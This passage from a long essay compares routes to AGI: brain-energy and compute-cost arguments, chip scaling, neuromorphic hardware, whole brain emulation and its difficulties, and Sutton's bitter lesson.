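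But f compares a brain with a simulation of a brain, and the calculation includes no AI system. Stiefel and Coggan defend applying it to AI by saying that any machine as intelligent as a person must carry out the same amount of computation, by whatever method, and they rule out clever shortcuts in advance. They compare a car with an ox, which must do the same work to pull a cart the same distance. But physics doesn't fix the work needed to solve a problem as it does the work needed to move a cart. In Sandberg's example, a person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a computer takes microseconds. The person's brain uses 72,000 joules in that hour. A 150-watt laptop processor would use 0.15 joules even if it took a millisecond, making it almost half a million times more efficient than the brain at this task.

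AI systems offer another test. If matching one brain takes 12 watts times f, then a rack of AI chips drawing 100 kilowatts would match only about 30 neurons, roughly the number that control a lobster's stomach. Yet such racks run language models that write software and do advanced mathematics. Sandberg made the same objection to Krauss in 2016, when graphics cards could already transcribe speech fairly well.

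Thermodynamics doesn't support the argument either. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. An H100 uses over 200 million times that for each FLOP. One FLOP erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but engineering plainly sets the limit on today's chips.

Coggan has since described the result more accurately. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) call it the cost of mimicking the human brain, which the Blue Brain figures can support. They also make a more modest case for studying biology, because AI's demand for electricity keeps growing and brains are the most efficient computers we know of. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, as of 2025 the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year, while the hardware's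 efficiency improved by about 40 per cent. That is a good reason to want better chips, but it doesn't show that AGI requires them.

### A million dollars an hour

Even if a machine's electricity is affordable, the machine can still cost too much to build and rent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) asked in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* what it would take for AI to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less. They started with estimates of about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, then multiplied by roughly a thousand because it takes many artificial neurons to match one real neuron, and by another hundred because a neuron computes whether to fire even when it stays silent. The result was 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

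They assumed that an H100 would deliver 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rent for $2.50 an hour in bulk. An AGI that needed as much computation as they estimated the brain uses would then require between 100,000 and a million chips, and cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, or very roughly $1 million. At the top of the range, electricity alone would cost $100,000 an hour. Their target of $25 an hour required costs to fall by a factor of about 100,000, but they expected hardware to become only 10 to 100 times cheaper by 2043. They gave the target a 16 per cent chance of being met. They then multiplied this by the probabilities of nine other conditions, such as cheap robots and no major war, to get a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

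Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more than 99 per cent sure that if AGI as cheap as human labour did arrive by 2043, contrary to their forecast, it would be because it needed far less computation than a brain. A call-centre worker's brain evolved to run a sense of smell and athletic reflexes, and it runs them during every call, but software can leave them out. People who quote the million-dollar figure tend not to mention this view.

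Costs have since fallen much as that passage suggests. Chips have improved at an ordinary pace. If they improve by 40 per cent a year, the electricity for the same calculation would cost about a third of what it did in mid-2023. Software has improved much faster. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (word fragments). This was mostly because developers learned to get the same performance from much smaller models.

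In 2025 a leading model's output typically cost $10 to $15 per million tokens. At the higher price, a model writing 100 tokens a second costs $5.40 an hour, plus a charge for the text it reads. That is about 46,000 times less than the bottom of the 2023 range. Such models are not yet AGI by the definition used here, because they mostly stop learning after training. But they do a good deal of expert work, and adding the missing abilities probably wouldn't multiply the cost by tens of thousands. The million dollars is better read as an estimate for emulating a brain, and even that estimate assumes a high figure for the computation required.

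### Whether chips are still getting better

Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that hardware has nearly stopped improving. If it did stop, all further efficiency gains in AI would have to come from software. Dettmers, who works at the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University, is known for finding ways to run language models with less precise numbers.

He starts from the fact that a chip has to bring data together before it can combine it. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic more efficient, but the data still has to cross the chip, and he says the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. A processor's small, close memory is faster than its larger, more distant memory even when both use the same technology. He writes that designers could easily make a chip that does 10^19 FLOP/s, but that no memory could supply data fast enough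 for the arithmetic to be useful. Zanichelli and colleagues found that memory and the links between chips also now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than processing power does.

Dettmers thinks that GPUs, the graphics chips that became AI's main accelerators, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as units built for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and less precise numbers (16 bits, then 8, then 4). He expected gains from better-designed racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. Because each equal gain in AI performance takes exponentially more computing, he expected scaling to keep working for only one or two more years. He concludes that AGI, which for him includes physical work, won't happen, rather than that AI needs a new kind of chip. But anyone who accepts his view of GPUs and still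 expects AGI has a reason to look for different hardware.

Dan Fu, who teaches at the University of California, San Diego and leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply the same month. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and systems answering users often use less than 10 per cent. Better software could recover much of the unused capacity. Fu also pointed out that the models then available had been trained on old hardware, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters would produce.

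Fu is right that there is headroom, but it is limited to a factor of five for training and somewhat more than ten for use. Some of it may also come from the problem Dettmers describes, since a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. When they debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), they agreed on more than the titles of their pieces suggest, including how useful AI agents had become.

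Hardware progress since 2018 is some evidence against Dettmers's argument. In figures that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected, Nvidia's main AI system did about eight times as much arithmetic per dollar in 2023 as in 2017. Dettmers could fairly answer that this came from the one-off improvements on his list, and in the same figures a dollar bought no more transistors in 2023 than in 2020. The gains from Blackwell to Rubin are harder to explain that way. Both chips are measured on 8-bit arithmetic, so a switch to less precise numbers can't account for the gains, which are also larger than the previous generation's. However, these are gains in performance per watt, and Dettmers was writing about performance per dollar.

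### The brain's own physics

The third complaint doesn't depend on the cost of chips. *The modern phlogiston*, an article in The Conversation by an engineer and neuroscientist, argues that a computer running a model of thinking shouldn't be expected to think, just as a computer running a model of fire doesn't burst into flames. It compares AI researchers to someone who wants to fly from Melbourne to London but keeps building flight simulators, which leave the traveller in Melbourne however good they are.

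It proposes building inorganic brain tissue instead. Besides sending spikes, neurons produce electromagnetic fields that can affect their neighbours. A chip made from materials chipmakers already have could reproduce both effects physically instead of calculating them. Researchers would then learn how the chip works by experimenting, as the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a full theory of flight.

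The proposal is reasonable and probably worth trying. But the comparison with flight has the same weakness as Atilgan's comparison with water, because much of what we want from thinking is information, which a computer really does produce. If the fields affect when neurons fire, a simulation can include their effects with some extra computation. The article doesn't name a task that a physical field can support and a computed one can't, which it would need to do to show that such a simulation isn't enough.

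The article also cites the fact that computers have not produced AGI since the 1950s as evidence that something is missing. This was more persuasive when the leading examples of AI were a chess program and a program that won a quiz show.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives a subtler reason to care about physics in his 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm, a learning method. He observes that computer science depends on separating software from hardware. The same program runs identically on any suitable machine, so its knowledge survives when the machine breaks and is in that sense immortal. Engineers make this possible by forcing billions of transistors to act as perfect on-off switches, which takes a lot of power and very precise manufacturing.

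Hinton asked what would happen if computers no longer had to run the same program identically on every copy of the hardware. A neural network mostly multiplies activity levels by connection strengths and adds the results. In an analogue circuit, voltages can represent the activities and conductances the strengths. The current through each connection is then the product of the two, and currents that flow into the same wire add together. Such a circuit can use very little energy. But no two copies would be quite alike, so each would have to learn to use its own quirks, as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit did in an early example. What one circuit learned would be useless in another, and would be lost when the circuit died. Hinton called this mortal computation, and suggested that it may be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts.

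Circuits whose exact behaviour is unknown need a different way of learning, because backpropagation requires an exact model of the calculation it corrects. The forward-forward algorithm avoids this requirement. It shows the network real and fake data, and each layer adjusts its own connections to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake. Hinton found that it came close to backpropagation on small problems, but learned somewhat more slowly and in some cases generalised less well.

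Hinton's argument is about energy and manufacturing. He doesn't claim that digital machines can't be intelligent, and in 2023 he came to think that they may have the better design. A thousand digital copies of a model can each read different books, then combine the changes to their connections so that every copy learns from all the books. Mortal machines would have to teach each other slowly by example, as people do.

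### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic hardware copies the brain's layout but usually keeps the reliability of digital circuits. In a conventional computer, memory and processor are separate, so changing one connection in a network means fetching a number, altering it and sending it back. *AHaH Computing* (2014) argues that moving data back and forth like this makes it impractical to simulate anything as large and changeable as a brain. It estimates that simulating a human-sized cortex in real time would take over 7 gigawatts on the kind of machine IBM had used to simulate a billion neurons.

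A neuromorphic chip instead has many small cores, each with its own memory for a group of neurons and their synapses. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message identifying that neuron. The receiving cores look up which of their neurons it connects to and add the strength of each synapse to the connected neuron's running total. The totals leak away between messages, as the voltage in a real neuron does. A neuron fires when its total passes a threshold. The chip's hardware thus performs event-driven simulation, in which a synapse requires almost no computation until a spike reaches it.

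Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to all of another 1,000. A GPU would normally do a million multiplications at each step, one for each connection. If only 2 per cent of the sending neurons fire, a neuromorphic chip does 20,000 additions, and if nine-tenths of the connections are also missing, it does 2,000. Brains save energy in much the same way. Sandberg calculates that the human brain has enough energy for no more than about 1 per cent of its neurons to fire at once. Chiel and colleagues also point out that fully connected networks scale badly, because doubling the neurons quadruples the connections.

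The saving disappears when most of the neurons are active, as they are in an ordinary neural network. GPUs can also fetch a connection's strength once and use it for hundreds of users' requests, so they move less data per request. Neuromorphic chips therefore do best with sparse networks that handle one stream of input at a time and have to respond quickly.

### Results so far

Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey followed in 2025 with more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses on about 2,000 watts. Neither comes close to the brain's efficiency. Matching the human brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take about 800 to 8,000 Hala Points, drawing 2 to 20 megawatts. The neurons on these chips are also much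 simpler than real ones.

A machine's neuron count also doesn't measure what it can do. Intel says that Hala Point performs over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, several times as many as an H100. But Intel measured this on a test network that had nine-tenths of its connections removed and received random noise as input.

Results on real tasks are more mixed. In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed work on the first Loihi chip and found that conventional networks gained little or nothing from it. But networks that used sparse spikes, feedback and precise timing did some calculations using orders of magnitude less time and energy than the best conventional methods. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2. It produced text up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small GPU, using half the energy.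 They had redesigned the model to avoid multiplying matrices, so these gains don't come from the chip alone.

The largest gains on a language model came from a chip that doesn't use spikes. IBM's NorthPole keeps its memory beside its processing units but otherwise runs ordinary neural networks. In 2024, IBM reported that 16 NorthPole chips ran a model with 3 billion parameters in under a millisecond per token. They were 47 times as fast as the most energy-efficient GPU in the comparison and 73 times as energy-efficient as the fastest GPU, which was a different one. Each NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so storing a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take more than 2,200 chips.

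## The case for emulation as the surest route

Better chips still need a program to run. An emulation would copy its program from a brain, where it already runs. Emulation can therefore look like the surest route to AGI, even to people who think it slow and expensive, because it seems to need a great deal of microscopy and computing but no conceptual breakthrough.

### Scan, translate, run

The best-known version of the argument is the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, which came out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Their plan has three steps:

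1. Preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces that a microscope can handle, and image all of it finely enough to see the thinnest axons, which can be 50 nanometres across or less.
2. Use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, find its synapses, identify the type of cell, and estimate numbers such as the strength of each connection. The result is a database of the brain's parts.
3. Give each part a rule for how it changes from one moment to the next, and apply all the rules over and over, with a simulated body and surroundings attached.

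If the database and the rules are right, the model should do whatever the brain does. Suppose the brain combines a shape and a colour into one object by having neurons fire in rhythm. Accurate model neurons would fire in the same rhythm without anyone having to know about it or program it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex responds to signals from knowing why it is built that way, and think emulation mostly needs the first. Sandberg's *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013) describes the goal as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

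The plan's most important assumption is what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level at which a modeller can replace the finer details with a simple summary. Computers have such a level. A slightly high voltage still counts as a 1, so an emulator can copy the bits and ignore the electrons. Emulation won't work if the brain is instead like a turbulent fluid, which has no such level because small eddies keep changing the large ones.

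Most participants at the workshop guessed that the right level of detail lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of chemicals inside each part of a cell. Two hoped for something simpler, and two suspected that early emulations would have to follow individual protein complexes. To model the brain as a set of regions, a team has to know what each region computes, which is very hard to find out. To model it as molecules, the team needs mostly well-understood physics, but vastly more data and computing. More computing can therefore replace some of the understanding, provided the team can collect the data.

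Sandberg and Bostrom also liked emulation because its goal seemed measurable, unlike AI's. They set out a series of achievements: a list of the brain's parts and a complete scan; a database combining the two; a model that produces brain-like activity such as deep sleep; one with the full range of human behaviour and learning; and one recognisable as a copy of a particular person. The fourth would be an AGI. But only the first few are easy to measure. A team can count the cubic millimetres it has scanned, but it can't tell how far it is from a model that thinks, because it doesn't know what the scan missed. AI has gained many measures of progress since 2008, though people disagree about which of them would show AGI.

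### Two later versions

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect scale separation in *The Age of Em*, quoted in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023). He argues that brains exist to process signals and that evolution has made them do so reliably. A brain would work poorly if every stray chemical event changed its signals, so the variables that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work, although they reproduce only the signals. Hanson concludes that people will understand how each brain cell handles signals within a thousand years at most, and that emulation will eventually follow because a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do.

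Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit is a reason to doubt this argument, because evolution used stray electrical effects there instead of shutting them out. Hanson could reply that the circuit ran differently on other chips, whereas a brain has to keep working through fevers, hunger and old age. That seems fair, but it shows only that the brain's signals are robust, not that they are few or simple. The artificial ear is weaker evidence, because a living brain learns to interpret the implant's crude signal, and an emulation would have no living brain to do this. A thousand years is also a long time to allow, so someone could accept the whole argument and still expect engineered AI to arrive centuries earlier.

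Schons makes a more practical case in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Schons thought emulation was absurd in 2023 but changed position after a year of research, largely because of three advances in brain mapping: gels that swell brain tissue until ordinary microscopes can resolve synapses, protein tags that give each neuron its own colour, and software that corrects the tracing of neurons.

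Schons doesn't think a wiring map is enough, and counts some glial cells, hormones and plasticity among the essentials. No existing model has all of them. Schons thinks the obstacle for modellers is setting the parameters in their equations correctly. Even a simple model neuron has hundreds of parameters, and detailed ones often have millions. The best way to set them is to record living neurons, but the best optical methods record about a million cells at a time, and a mouse has 70 million neurons.

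Schons would therefore start with animals that have fewer than a million neurons, where researchers can record a brain's activity and then map the same brain. If they learned to predict activity from structure and molecules, they could apply that to larger brains that nobody can record in full. Schons calls this step speculative. The first human emulation would probably combine data from many people. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AGI, because averaging several people's wiring wouldn't average their knowledge. A generic brain would probably have to be taught, so the emulation would need a good model of learning.

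### How much understanding the plan needs

Sandberg and Bostrom admit that emulation needs some understanding of what the brain's parts do, both to decide which data to collect and to test the results. Randal Koene, who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and took part in the workshop, thinks they passed over the hardest part, which is getting from a scan to a working model. He told Muehlhauser in *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014) that the participants mostly agree the report wasn't really a roadmap, because it concentrated on scanning and didn't explain that step. Carboncopies, the foundation Koene started, has a group working on a new edition.

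Koene's own answer is system identification, which means treating a piece of brain as a closed box and finding a formula that turns its inputs into its outputs. Ted Berger used this method to build an artificial replacement for part of the hippocampus. A simplified version of the formula is

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(a) x(t − a) + ΣΣ k₂(a, b) x(t − a) x(t − b) + …

Here x is the input signal and y is the output signal at time t. The first sum adds up the effects of earlier inputs, where k₁(a) is the weight of an input that arrived a milliseconds earlier. The double sum covers pairs of inputs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The modeller fits the k's to recordings and doesn't have to know what produces their values. Koene would divide the brain into many small boxes, fit a model of this kind to each one, and connect them.

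This works well if the box has a short memory. A memory of 100 milliseconds, divided into one-millisecond steps, gives about 5,000 pairs of moments to consider, but a memory of eight hours gives about 400 trillion, and no experiment could fit them all. For the longer memory, the modeller would have to find out what the cell stores and model that directly.

Some neurons do seem to remember for that long. Byrnes gives the example of taste aversion, in which an animal learns to avoid a food that it ate a few hours before feeling sick. In 2015 researchers found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex. A new taste sets off two molecular processes there within about half an hour, and one winds down after three hours and the other after eight. An experimenter who assumed that only the last few seconds mattered would get data that made no sense. An AGI could do without taste aversion, but Byrnes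 suspects that similar processes affect ordinary thinking, since an idea seems easier to recall three hours after using it than a day after.

Another of Byrnes's examples comes from breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these cells, and researchers took about twenty years to explain how they fired together, even though the cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what behaviour they wanted to explain. In a 2008 model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, which usually receive signals, and the chemicals spread to neighbouring cells. A map of the synapses alone would have shown unconnected neurons. As with the lobster's stomach, a line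 of code could have produced the same rhythm.

Byrnes also doubts that emulating the brain without understanding it would save work. The saving depends on the common assumption that the brain builds an enormous number of different circuits from a few kinds of part, which would make the parts easier to describe than the circuits. But the brain also has many odd parts, such as a junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two and one of them sends signals from its dendrites. And Byrnes argues that the brain can't have more than a few thousand functions, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. This limit is rough, since genes act in combination, but it makes the assumption much less obvious.

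Byrnes, like Sandberg and Bostrom, would begin with a map of a human brain. In his approach, researchers would then work out what each part does and go back to measure anything the scan had missed. The finished program would look like ordinary machine-learning code, with named parts such as "value function", and a large file of numbers holding one person's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would instead produce a list of billions of neurons with their types and connections, which nobody could read.

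Koene has moved some way towards this view. In 2014 he agreed that emulation doesn't need total understanding. In *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021), a Brain Inspired podcast interview, he called his earlier position a bit naive because it assumed that researchers would collect the right data and choose the right model. They have to test both, and to check a model of a particular person's hippocampus, they must first know what a human hippocampus does. Koene thinks they will need to understand a great deal about brains in general, though not everything about that person.

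One test requires less understanding. A model of a patch of cortex passes if it fires as the real patch does when given the same inputs, even if nobody knows what the firing means. Emulation without understanding may therefore be possible, but it depends on recordings that nobody can yet make across a mammal's whole brain. A failed test also gives little hint of what the model is missing.

### Learning from behaviour instead

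Some people would not model the cells either. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a member of a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" proposes filling a laboratory with cameras and sensors, recording everything a mouse does, and training a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. Brain scans could later provide extra data. Strictly speaking, this would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

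In 1950 Alan Turing gave a reason to doubt that a machine's behaviour reveals the rules it follows. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict a new one. Trying every number would take about 630 million years. He thought that even a thousand years of watching a machine might not be enough. Turing was defending the idea that people might be machines, and he argued that our failure to find the rules of human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. Later writers turned this into an argument, known as Turing's wager, that nobody could work out a mathematical model of the brain in a reasonable time.

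Turing's remark is a stronger objection to learning from recorded behaviour than to scanning brains. Someone allowed to open the Manchester computer and read its memory could have copied the program in an afternoon. Human behaviour is also much more regular than the output of a program written to be unpredictable, which is why language models learn so much from text. But a scan shows a cell's shape and not the rules it follows, so researchers still have to infer the rules for each kind of cell from its behaviour, which is a smaller version of the problem Turing described.

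### Mandelbaum's dilemma

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), argues that emulation loses its main attraction once people admit how much detail it needs. A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. They can make a steadily firing neuron fire in bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can make a person calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing the wiring.

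Mandelbaum sees two ways to respond. One is to accept that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, as the philosopher Ned Block argues, in which case a software copy would not be conscious. The other is to say that the processes that matter can be copied but lie below the level of neurons. Emulation would then require far more data and knowledge, and would no longer offer a way to copy a mind without understanding how it works.

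The second half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed copying only the wiring, and most of their workshop favoured levels of detail that include membrane voltages and chemical concentrations. More detail also doesn't always require more understanding. On their account, a lower-level model needs less understanding but more data and computing. In practice Mandelbaum is partly right, because someone has to know which chemicals to measure, and finding out can take a long time, as it did with the oxytocin neurons.

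Mandelbaum also worries that an emulation without feelings would have no desires and so would do nothing, like a giant calculator that nobody knows how to operate. This could happen if the emulation left out the brain chemistry behind motivation. But if it reproduces everything that makes a person get up and start work, it will start work too, whether or not it feels anything.

### A brain that cannot learn

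Plasticity is a more serious problem. A model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or perhaps minutes, but it couldn't form lasting memories or learn a skill. Language models also have fixed connections while in use, but they can use the text of the conversation so far, and a brain has no such record. An emulation with fixed synapses would therefore be more limited than a language model, and would fall well short of AGI.

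Neuroscientists do have equations for plasticity. A common one depends on timing. Let Δt be the time from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one. The change in the strength of the synapse, Δw, is then

Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −B e^(Δt/τ) if the receiver fires first (Δt < 0)

A and B set the size of the changes, and τ is typically around 20 milliseconds. A synapse grows stronger if it seems to have helped cause the spike and weaker if it fired too late. The effect fades to less than 1 per cent of its maximum at a gap of 100 milliseconds.

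Rules like this fit laboratory experiments in which researchers trigger spikes on a schedule, but nobody knows how well they hold in a brain during normal activity. The equation also has no term for sleep, stress, hormones or the genes a cell has switched on, all of which affect learning, and it can't explain an aversion that forms over hours. Brains change on several timescales at once, and researchers know least about the slowest changes. Synapses strengthen or weaken within a second, undergo lasting changes over minutes and hours, and appear or disappear over days and weeks.

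The rules by which synapses change are also the hardest to measure. To learn them, researchers would like to watch the same synapses for days in a living brain, but the microscopes that show synapses best work on dead tissue, and each piece shows only a single moment. Researchers can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but the conditions there are artificial. Small errors in the rules would also build up. If a model made a synapse 1 per cent too strong each day and nothing corrected it, after a year the synapse would be almost 38 times its correct strength. Real brains have mechanisms that correct such drift, and the model would need to include them.

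The rules are probably much the same in everyone, since most of what distinguishes two people seems to lie in their wiring. If so, researchers would have to find the rules only once. A team could also use machine learning to adjust the unknown rules until the model performs well. That might produce something intelligent, but the more of the model came from training, the less reason there would be to expect it to think like a person.

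### Which would come first

A team that solved plasticity would have a working model of how the cortex learns, probably well before it had finished the brainstem, the hormones and a complete scan. Someone could put that model in a larger network, leave out everything an AI doesn't need, and train it on whatever they liked. Because brain-inspired AI needs only the useful parts, while an emulation needs every part to be right, a project working towards emulation would probably make brain-inspired AGI possible first.

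This matters to people who hope to have emulations before any other kind of AGI, because a copy of a trustworthy person might be safer than a new kind of mind. Byrnes wishes someone could make an unreadable file that runs a single person who is kind and clever, and that can't be adapted to do anything else, but he doesn't believe it can be done. Even if emulations came first, he would expect their lead over other brain-like AGI to last a couple of years at most, unless something very strange happened. Others would have good reason to use the results. Flourish, for example, is studying the cortex to find its algorithm and doesn't plan to copy anyone.

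The argument assumes that a partial copy would be useful. A learning rule made of thousands of chemical equations that nobody understood might run too slowly to compete with engineered AI. The argument also applies much less to mapping than to emulation, because a connectome may record what an animal has learned without showing how. Neuroscientists have published thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it, but they still haven't found its algorithm. A map of the whole brain might reveal little more about that algorithm, though it could help a great deal with the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain many small groups of cells with different jobs.

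That is a good reply for people who want to map brains without speeding up AI, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to reach AGI by emulation. A map that doesn't reveal how the brain learns isn't enough to build an emulation that can learn.

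## The case that neither is needed

Engineers who don't plan to copy the brain don't have to solve plasticity or wait for a scan. They expect to reach AGI on conventional chips, with methods they improve by trial and measurement. Until recently they had to argue for this mostly from other technologies and AI's history, but now they can also point to what their systems do.

### Birds and aeroplanes

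The usual comparison is with flight. Tim Tyler writes in his undated essay *Against Whole Brain Emulation* that engineers didn't learn to fly by scanning birds, and that a helicopter is not much like a bird. He adds that water filters aren't scanned kidneys and submarines don't closely resemble fish, and concludes that it would be very strange if machine intelligence were much like ours.

The early aviators did study birds, though. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot, measured the lift of curved surfaces shaped like birds' wings and published *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards recover from a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the Wright brothers' gliders had wings that twisted in much the same way. Orville later said that he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning flight from birds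 to learning a trick from a magician, where you see how it works only once you know what to look for. Similarly, neuroscientists recognised what dopamine neurons were doing after Sutton had published the algorithm.

The successful aviators gave up flapping. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. In 1799 George Cayley separated the two, with a fixed wing for lift and a separate means of propulsion. The Wrights also came to distrust the published figures for lift, so in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. This history supports taking hints from biology and then making one's own measurements. It counts against emulation much more than against NeuroAI, and Tyler does not object to using the brain for clues.

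The comparison is weakest on what engineers knew. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the airspeed, S the wing's area, and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. Feathers and muscles matter only through their effect on these quantities, so an engineer who has the formula can forget about them. Nobody has a formula like this for intelligence. The scaling laws that developers use predict how a model's average error falls as it grows, but they don't say which abilities it will gain.

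Aeroplanes also can't do everything that birds do, such as landing on a twig or catching insects. That doesn't matter, because passengers wanted speed, but AGI has to cover the full range of human cognitive tasks, including the ones that engineers find difficult.

Tyler's list is selective, too. People with diabetes inject human insulin, or a slightly altered version, which microbes make from a copy of the gene. Chemists kept close to the original because insulin has to fit a receptor, and the fit depends on molecular detail. Engineers can drop biology's details when they can describe the job simply, as they could for lift. People disagree about whether intelligence is more like lift or more like insulin, and anyone who argues from flight is assuming it is more like lift.

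### Tyler's objections to emulation

Robin Hanson likens emulating a brain to running an old program on a new computer by imitating the old processor. Tyler objects that this is worth doing only when most of the complexity is in the program and the imitation processor is simple by comparison. He says a brain's large-scale structure mostly organises itself from the small parts as they interact with the environment, so the complexity is in the parts, which the modeller has to get right. Byrnes reached a similar conclusion from the brain's odd cells and synapses.

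This claim is too strong for an adult brain. Much of what a person knows came from the environment, but it is now stored in the synapses, where a scan could in principle copy it. Tyler grants that an emulation would already be trained, but replies that software can also learn quickly when the training data is on the internet, and later progress in AI has supported this reply.

The economic argument has held up only in part. Tyler expected the first powerful machine intelligences to complement people, because of economic pressure to avoid competing with them directly. But AI companies now sell agents that do the same work as programmers and office staff. Tyler was right, however, that emulation would struggle to attract money because it has no uses until it works. Early language models could already finish sentences, and revenue from each version since has paid for part of the next. A partial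 emulation would yield nothing to sell except data for neuroscientists.

Tyler also calls the brain's design awful because each connection has its own cable, while telephone networks share their lines. That is a fair complaint about brains, but emulations don't need the same wiring, since neuromorphic chips already send spikes from many neurons along shared wires. Tyler's better objection is that copied people would bring their own ambitions, and that nobody will buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to move to Australia and become a TV star.

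### A proof of existence

In replying to Krauss on energy, Sandberg writes that the resources the brain uses to compute are "merely a proof of existence" that systems that effective are possible. The brain's requirements set an upper limit on what the most efficient general intelligence would need, but no lower limit.

Sandberg gives some reasons to expect that other kinds of system could be intelligent too. Evolution had to build brains from cells with a particular metabolism, inside organisms that construct themselves from within, to solve the problems of one environment. Brains also can't directly do some useful calculations, though they may have clever ways to approximate them. A computer can invert a large matrix, for instance, by combining numbers from all over a network, but a neuron has only the signals that arrive at its own synapses.

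Sandberg also points out that by 2016 a network could learn to recognise objects in about a week, many months faster than a baby. Another had learned to complete analogies from 1.6 billion snippets of text in 85 minutes. These comparisons measure only time. A child learns from far fewer snippets, and so does better if the measure is how few examples a learner needs.

None of this shows that people could find such a system. Sandberg accepts that emulation makes sense if nobody can find another way to build AI, or if someone wants a copy of a particular brain. When he wrote that, engineered AI could label photographs and transcribe speech, and the first condition might well have been true.

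### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, who published temporal-difference learning, thinks the alternative to studying or emulating the brain is to use more computation. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he finds the same pattern repeated across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at once and is satisfying, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and someone overtakes them with a general method that can use as much of it as is available. The two methods that seem to scale without limit are search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

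Chess is the best-known case. Most researchers wanted programs that understood the game as people do, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some of those researchers objected that people don't play this way. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once designed programs to find edges and cylinders, but now they let neural networks learn what to look for.

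Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop trying to build in simple ideas about things like space or objects and build in only the methods that can discover such ideas. *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement in scenes where something moves, offers some support. On questions about which things are near or within a certain distance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6 per cent and people scored 71.3 per cent. The paper notes that the leading models did this without any built-in geometry. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions.

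The bitter lesson counts against less of neuroscience than the lesson's admirers often suppose. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", which usually comes from introspection or from experts in a game. A learning rule found in the cortex would be a general method, and Sutton would have no reason to reject it if it kept improving with more computation. Byrnes, who wants the cortex's learning algorithm and little else, could agree with nearly all of the essay. The lesson counts more strongly against copying the brain's specialised circuits one by one.

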